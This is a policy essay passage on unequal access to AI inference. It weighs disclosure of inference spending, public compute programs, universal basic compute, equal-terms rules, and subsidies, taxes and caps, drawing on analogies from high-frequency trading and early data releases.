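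Fund managers can ask the SEC to let them publish some holdings late. In *Uncovering Hedge Fund Skill from the Portfolio Holdings They Hide* (2013), Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues found that the shares in these requests did unusually well for up to a year. Managers were apparently hiding their best ideas. An exemption for valuable secrets protects the research behind them, but it also hides the cases that a regulator or researcher would most want to see.

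Publishing inference budgets should cause much less copying than publishing holdings did, because a list of holdings shows which shares to buy, while a spending total shows only that someone was looking for something.

### Confidential reports or publication

Companies will object that disclosing their spending reveals trade secrets, which is a fair objection to detailed figures. If a drug company's inference bill triples in the month that it hires specialists in one disease, its rivals can guess what it is researching. A yearly total hides most of this detail. California and New York let developers remove trade secrets from the documents they publish if they explain the omission and keep the full version for five years. Redaction works for a long safety report but not for a single number, because removing the number leaves nothing to publish. Reporting the number confidentially to the regulator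 avoids the problem unless the regulator leaks it.

Publishing inference spending could also reduce the reward for discovery. A rival that sees a fund spend $50 million on inference two years in a row may conclude there is something to find. This is a much weaker clue than the fund's holdings, but rivals get it for free. Confidential reports would not give rivals this clue, though heavy spenders may still spend less if they expect every large bill to lead to an investigation.

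Publicity might also provoke rivals to spend more. In Tullock's model of a contest for a prize V, a firm that expects its rival to spend Y does best by spending √(VY) − Y. Suppose the prize is $100 million. A firm that believes its rival is spending $4 million should spend $16 million. If it then learns that the true figure is $16 million, it should raise its own budget to $24 million. But if the true figure is $81 million, it should cut its budget to $9 million, because it has little chance of winning. Publicity therefore raises spending when firms have been underestimating rivals with modest budgets, and can lower it when they have been overestimating them. Confidential reports have neither effect because they don't change what firms believe about their rivals.

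The hardest objection to answer is that spending is a poor measure of advantage. The press has reported that Situational Awareness spends $18 million a year on Claude, but outsiders still can't tell whether the fund got its money's worth. A better-organized firm may get more from $1 million than a rival gets from $10 million. A regulator can partly overcome this by comparing the spending with trading records it already holds, but the public cannot. A single company's figure is nearly useless to ordinary readers, but figures for hundreds of companies over several years would let researchers test whether heavy spenders earn more.

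Those researchers do not need the figures immediately. Regulators could collect them in confidence and publish them by name two years later. If the price of a given result falls five- to tenfold a year, a result that cost $10 million would cost $100,000 to $400,000 by then. Many rivals could afford that, so the original spender would lose little by having its old budget published.

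## Policies to equalize access

Disclosure can show that one firm spends a thousand times more than another, but it doesn't help the smaller firm catch up. Access policies would change what each firm can buy. Governments could pay for computing power, give everyone an allowance of it, make providers treat all customers alike, or cap and tax the heaviest use.

### Equal prices, minimums and maximums

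"Equal access" can mean that everyone pays the same price per token, that everyone gets at least a certain amount of inference, or that nobody gets more than a certain amount. Suppose one firm has $10,000 and another has $10 million to search for a lighter turbine blade. Each attempt costs $10 and has a one-in-a-million chance of success, and the larger firm starts with a 20% bulk discount. Their chances of finding the design are:

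| Policy | $10,000 firm | $10 million firm | At least one of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (20% discount for the larger firm) | 0.1% | 71% | 71% |
| Equal price | 0.1% | 63% | 63% |
| Equal price and a minimum of $100,000 | 1.0% | 63% | 64% |
| Equal price and a maximum of $100,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 1.1% |

The equal price removes the discount but barely narrows the gap between the firms. The minimum makes the smaller firm ten times as likely to succeed, at a public cost of $90,000, but still leaves it far behind. The minimum would help more on an easier problem where one attempt in 10,000 succeeded, raising the smaller firm's chance from 10% to 63%.

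The token limit nearly closes the gap, but then probably nobody finds the blade. If the firms were forecasting a company's earnings instead, the limit would do much less harm, because most of the larger firm's profit would have come from other investors. It is hard to limit tokens for one kind of work without also limiting them for the other.

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) uses its title term for differences in power and outcomes that arise when some people have more or better AI agents than others. It distinguishes availability (whether someone can use an agent at all), quality (how capable the agent is) and quantity (how many agents someone can run). It compares running many agents to directing a workforce, and notes that agents can also compete directly by bidding and negotiating for their owners. Most access policies aim at availability, but a large inference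 budget mainly buys quantity.

Sharp and colleagues consider "universal basic agency" promising. Every citizen would be entitled to an agent good enough to be useful, even if other people could run better ones or more of them. They leave open how good the agent should be, and whether the government should provide it or subsidize private ones.

### Public computing programs

South Korea is about to try providing a minimum level of AI access nationwide. According to The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026), groups led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao will offer free chatbots and agents that connect to government systems. TechSpot's *South Korea is giving its entire population free access to AI* (2026) reports that there will be no token limits. The government will lend the three groups up to 512 Nvidia B200 chips and help with their running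 costs, but has not disclosed the total cost.

Companies in South Korea's free AI program have to keep essential functions free even after the government's computing power runs out, but they can charge for premium features, according to Bahk (2026), in *AI access is now basic right, presidential policy aide says*. The program therefore sets no upper limit on access. It also serves industrial policy: Stan (2026), in *South Korea will give all 52 million citizens free AI access*, reports that the services have to use 50% domestic models and that the program runs through 2030.

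Other public programs mostly serve researchers. Two of the largest computers in these programs, Britain's Isambard-AI and the EU's JUPITER, opened in 2025. For comparison, the hedge fund Situational Awareness spends $18 million a year on Claude, which would rent about 510 chips around the clock at $4 an hour each.

| | AI chips | Users |
|---|---|---|
| AI for All (South Korea) | Up to 512 | 51 million residents |
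| Isambard-AI (UK) | 5,448 | Approved projects, mostly research |
| JUPITER (EU) | About 24,000 | Approved research and industry projects |
| $18 million a year at $4 per chip-hour | About 510 | One hedge fund |

One fund's AI bill would pay for about as many chips as the South Korean government is lending for the whole population. This comparison overstates the fund's use, because part of its bill is Anthropic's profit. At a 70% margin, the fund's work would need only about 150 chips. The Korean companies will also add their own chips. They will have to, because 512 chips is one for every 100,000 people, which would support unlimited use only if most people asked short questions.

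The research computers are much larger than the fund's share, but many projects divide their capacity, and much of the work is training and scientific simulation. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes public-interest users, academics and smaller firms as having orders of magnitude less computing power than the leading companies. The United States has a similar program, the National AI Research Resource, which began as a pilot in January 2024 and relied heavily on computing power that agencies and companies contributed.

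*AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends expanding such programs to cover inference, with priority for public-interest uses and independent review of who qualifies. A university could then run a million attempts at a problem that no company has a reason to solve. The review would also give the government some control over what the inference is used for, which a general subsidy would not.

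Haggard (2026), in *Why South Korea Is Giving 51 Million People Unlimited AI*, cautions that a government can decide to provide access, but whether people gain depends on how AI affects their work and how others use it to make decisions about them.

### Universal basic compute

A government could also give people an allowance of AI use to spend as they like. OpenAI's Sam Altman has proposed "universal basic compute", in which everyone would get a monthly share of a future model's capacity. Frazier (2026), in *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems*, objects that this would give one company too much control. Frazier instead proposes a federal "Token Floor", in which the US Treasury would buy tokens in bulk and each American could spend a monthly allocation with any certified provider. A levy on large AI providers' revenue or money from the existing fund that supports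 broadband access could pay for it.

An allowance of $10 a month for each of about 340 million Americans would cost $41 billion a year before any bulk discount. If all 50 employees of the $10,000 firm used their allowances for its work, the firm would gain $6,000 a year, and its rival would still have 625 times as much to spend. As prices fall, both the $10 allowance and the rival's $10 million would buy more each year.

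The allowance would do more for the restaurant owner in Frazier's example, whose landlord has used AI to draft an eviction notice. Answering the notice may take only a few dollars of inference, so the landlord's ability to spend thousands would matter little. But the allowance would not help people who don't know they need it, such as those who got worse prices through weaker agents in Anthropic's bargaining experiment.

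In *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*, Weeks reports that Altman has since shown more interest in collective ownership of computing power or company shares, and warns that such schemes could make people dependent on private companies. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a related idea, "universal basic capital", which would give everyone a right to part of the income from capital, for example through shares in AI companies. Unlike an allowance, this would compensate people who never use AI, including investors who sold their shares to a better-informed fund, but it would not help the smaller firm find its turbine blade.

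### Equal terms from providers

An equal-terms rule would end private discounts and early access for favoured customers by requiring providers to offer every customer the same models, speeds and prices from the same day. The United States imposed a similar duty on railroads in 1887, when large shippers were getting secret rebates. An equal-terms rule would not affect a laboratory's use of its own models unless it also limited how long the laboratory could keep them to itself.

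A rule requiring equal access to models would need exceptions for safety. Without them, Anthropic would have had to release Claude Mythos Preview to everyone or to no one, instead of letting the defenders in Project Glasswing use it first.

Charging everyone the same price also excludes people who can't pay it. *Artificial Intelligence for the few* compares the prices of OpenAI's subscriptions with a United Nations target for broadband, which should cost at most 2% of national income per person. A $20 monthly plan meets the target only where that income is at least $12,000 a year, and a $200 plan would require $120,000. The essay found no country where the $200 plan met the target. In Uganda, a year of the plan cost more than average annual income.

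Meta's Mark Zuckerberg has proposed giving everyone free or affordable access and selling additional access through a "dynamic auction mechanism", according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). Even if all bidders faced the same rules, those with the most money could still buy the most. Frazier also objects that an auction does not guarantee anyone anything.

### When rain slowed the fastest traders

Two episodes in financial markets show what can happen when unequal access ends. The first microwave network between Chicago and New York opened at the end of 2010. Microwave links were about 30% faster than fibre-optic cable, but only a few trading firms could use them, because the US communications regulator restricted the number of licences. When heavy rain or snow disrupted the links, these firms had to fall back on cable.

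In *Every cloud has a silver lining*, Shkilko and Sokolov (2016) used the weather to measure the effect of the speed advantage. They added up the rain and snow recorded by 83 weather stations along the route in each 15-minute interval of 2011 and 2012. About a tenth of the intervals had heavy precipitation, which lasted 49 minutes at a time on average. They examined New York trading in 100 exchange-traded funds whose prices often follow futures prices in Chicago.

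During heavy precipitation, market makers' losses from adverse selection fell by about 7%, investors paid narrower spreads, and prices were less volatile. The published version reports declines of up to 6.7% in adverse selection and 5.2% in trading costs. The effect held when it rained heavily only in Ohio, where few traders work, so the weather's effect on the mood of traders in Chicago and New York is unlikely to explain it. Rain over Colorado, Utah and Wyoming had no effect.

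In the winter of 2012–13, one network's owner stopped renting capacity to a few firms and began selling the latest prices to anyone for a small fee. Competitors soon did the same. After that, rain stopped affecting trading costs. Adverse selection, spreads and volatility were lower in February to April 2013 than in September to November 2012, and trading volume was higher. Other market changes could have contributed to that difference, but they would not easily explain why the effect of rain disappeared. *Every Cloud Has a Silver Lining* (Shkilko and Sokolov, 2020) also found that the lasting change increased the gains from trade.

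Traders kept competing on speed after they got equal access to prices sent by microwave. By 2016, American traders were switching to laser links, and a company had proposed a tower in Britain nearly as tall as the Eiffel Tower to send signals to the rest of Europe. The policy was still useful because investors had paid less in the meantime.

Traders wanted the network's capacity to get prices, and its owner shared those prices. An AI provider could do something similar by running one expensive forecast of every large company's earnings and selling it cheaply to all investors. A private $10 million forecast would then be worth less, and firms would not each have to pay for the same work. But this would work only for questions that the provider could anticipate.

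### A survey sold two seconds early

The other episode makes equal access look less beneficial. The University of Michigan publishes an index of consumer confidence that can move share prices. Thomson Reuters, a news and data company, paid more than $1 million for the right to distribute it. From 2007 it sent the index to high-speed clients at 9:54:58, two seconds before its other customers. Only about a dozen firms subscribed to the early release, each paying over $6,000 a month. The company ended the practice in July 2013 under pressure from New York's attorney general.

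*Early peek advantage?* (Hu, Pan and Wang, 2017) examined 54 of these early releases from 2009 to 2013 and 34 releases after the practice ended. In the first second of early access, traders exchanged an average of 2,855 S&P 500 futures contracts, compared with 87 per second at a quiet time. On days with bad news, the price fell by 10.4 basis points in that second, mostly within the first 200 milliseconds, and hardly moved afterwards. When everyone else got the number, they could trade at a price that already reflected it.

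For comparison, Hu and colleagues used a survey of service businesses that everyone received at once.

| Average price move after a surprise of typical size, 2009–2013 | First second | Next four seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer index, sold early | 8.3 basis points | −0.4 (not significant) |
| Services index, released to all at once | 8.5 basis points | 3.1 basis points |

After early access ended, prices took longer to adjust to the consumer index. Hu and colleagues conclude that selling the index early made prices accurate sooner and may have reduced fast traders' advantage over other investors. Fast traders traded mostly with each other after an early release, whereas after a simultaneous release they still read the index first and could trade on it with slower investors.

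Some traders still lost money in those two seconds. If a futures contract was worth $60,000, a client who caught the whole 10.4-point fall on 100 contracts made about $6,200, roughly a month's fee. In *Tiered Information Disclosure*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2019) found that traders in individual Nasdaq shares who took others' offers in the two seconds made substantial profits, which could raise costs for other investors. Hu and colleagues also assume that ordinary investors knew about the arrangement and could avoid trading at that moment, although it was widely publicized only in June 2013.

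Rain took away the fast firms' advantage, but the simultaneous release did not, because those firms still had faster computers. Giving everyone the same input at the same moment does not equalize what they can do with it. Similarly, two firms that get a new AI model on the same day are still unequal if only one of them can run a million copies of it.

The result probably also depends on how simple the information is. In *How Quickly Do Markets Learn?*, Jackson, Jiang and Mitts studied a period when the US Securities and Exchange Commission accidentally gave some investors company filings before the public. Prices took minutes to reflect the filings. A forecast that takes a month of inference is more like a long filing than a single number, and its owner can trade on it for much longer than 200 milliseconds.

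### Cables of equal length

Some exchanges also equalize access among customers who rent space in their buildings. Customers in the racks nearest the exchange's computers would otherwise have a slight advantage, so these exchanges give every customer a cable of the same length and coil up what the nearer ones don't need.

Light in a fibre-optic cable travels about 20 centimetres per nanosecond, so a cable 50 metres shorter would save 250 nanoseconds. In London's races, the winner most often beat the runner-up by 5 to 10 microseconds, 20 to 40 times as long. So equal cables would have changed the result of only the closest races.

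The exchanges' rules ended the contest for the nearest rack, but the first order to arrive still won, so firms could still compete with faster computers, better software and quicker links to other cities. In 2020 the New York Stock Exchange had to adopt another rule so that antennas on a radio pole on its own grounds would not have a shorter connection than those on a pole outside. Similarly, if an AI provider gave all customers the same speed, they could compete on how many agents they ran and how well they organized them.

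### Subsidies, taxes and caps

Subsidizing inference can increase total spending in a wasteful race. In Tullock's model of a contest, two equal firms competing for a $100 million prize each buy $25 million of inference. If the government pays half of one firm's bill, that firm buys $44 million worth and its rival buys $22 million. The subsidy raises the firm's chance of winning from 50% to 67%, which either narrows an existing disadvantage or creates a new advantage. But it also raises total inference purchases from $50 million to $67 million for the same prize.

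This is a good reason not to subsidize inference for earnings forecasts, but a much weaker reason not to subsidize it for turbine blade design, where more inference may produce a better blade or produce it sooner. Public programs can limit the problem by favouring research whose results everyone can use.

A tax has the opposite effect. If a 100% tax doubled the price of inference, each unsubsidized firm in the same contest would still pay $25 million, but half would go to the government. The firms would use half as much computing power and have the same chances of winning. A tax on a pure race turns some of the waste into public revenue. The same tax on a search for new designs would reduce the number of discoveries.

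A tax on very large use could exempt small firms. Suppose a 50% tax applied to inference above $1 million a year. The firm with $10 million would get $7 million of inference and pay $3 million in tax, and its chance of finding the one-in-a-million turbine blade would fall from 63% to 50%. The firm could avoid the tax by dividing the work among ten subsidiaries that each spent $1 million. A laboratory that runs its own models has no inference bill to tax, so the government would have to count tokens or chips instead.

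Caps have the same weakness. Under a per-provider limit, a customer could buy five times as much by using five providers. If one country set a limit, customers would move the work abroad or to an open model on private chips. An overseas fund could still buy American shares using a forecast that an American fund was not allowed to produce. The confidential customer lists discussed earlier would let a regulator add up purchases across providers, but not across countries that don't share their records. Evading a cap would still take some time and money, and a cap would probably stop cautious companies more often than determined ones.

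Rationing is easier to justify in a shortage, because somebody has to go without. *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (2025) proposes a public utility that would provide a shared pool of models and computing power. Like an electricity grid operator, it would move less urgent work out of busy periods and adjust inference budgets to the energy available. This would protect a hospital's access during busy periods but hardly affect a fund that could run its month-long search at night.

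Sharp and colleagues warn that caps could hold back innovation and that forced sharing of computing power could divert it from large projects that benefit society. They also warn that a single public provider could lock people in and weaken competition. Frazier's plan avoids the risks of a single provider by letting people choose their provider, and South Korea reduces them by using three groups of companies.

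### Wider access and misuse

Cheap inference also helps criminals. Soon after OpenAI announced its o3 model, Anton Leicht argued in *The Politics of Inference Scaling* that expensive inference makes misuse harder in the short term, because most people who want to do harm have little money and the best results come from a few large data centers whose owners screen requests. A subsidy would weaken the first barrier, lack of money. An allowance of $10 a month would not pay for a search like Anthropic's test on smart contracts, which cost $3,476, but a thief who stole one month's allowance from about 350 people could afford it.

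Zuckerberg replies that one person with superhuman hacking tools could break every system, while universal access would make every system more secure. PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once* points out that this leaves out the case in between, where access is broad but unequal. If everyone has a minimum level of access and an attacker has a thousand times more, the attacker can still find flaws that the software's owner can't afford to look for. Defenders also have to get fixes to their users before attackers exploit the flaws.

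A more practical reply is that an allowance need not include the most dangerous abilities. Providers could apply the same safeguards to free and paying users and reserve their strongest hacking tools for verified defenders, as in Project Glasswing. For those tools, safety conflicts directly with equal access, and the restriction gives the chosen organizations an advantage.

Enforcing caps requires surveillance. Leicht notes that governments can watch a few large data centers fairly easily, but expects this to work only until costs fall and powerful AI can run in more places. Governments rarely give up surveillance powers, so the monitoring could continue after it stops being useful.

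### The politics of unequal access

Like Ord, Leicht pointed out that rich and poor users would no longer have the same AI, but he focused on how people would use this fact in politics. He expected complaints about it to be effective even if cheap models were nearly as good as expensive ones, because voters would see high prices and conclude that a rich elite was keeping the best AI for itself. Groups worried about losing jobs to AI would have a strong reason to spread this story. By September 2026, at least one British commentator was making the case from the user's side, in *Access to AI compute is a social justice issue* (O'Malley, 2026).

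Leicht advised people who want to slow AI down for safety reasons not to adopt the argument, because disputes about inequality tend to harden political divisions. Slowing AI down and equalizing access can also require opposite policies, since a larger allowance for everyone means more AI use. He was sceptical of governments providing AI themselves, which he thought had gone badly so far.

A country can't store inference the way it stores oil, so even a freely downloadable model is of limited use without enough chips to run it. South Korea's program is partly a response to this problem, since one of its aims is to rely less on American and Chinese systems. Public computing power gives a government a minimum supply of inference that no foreign provider can withdraw, though a rival state with more chips could still run more.
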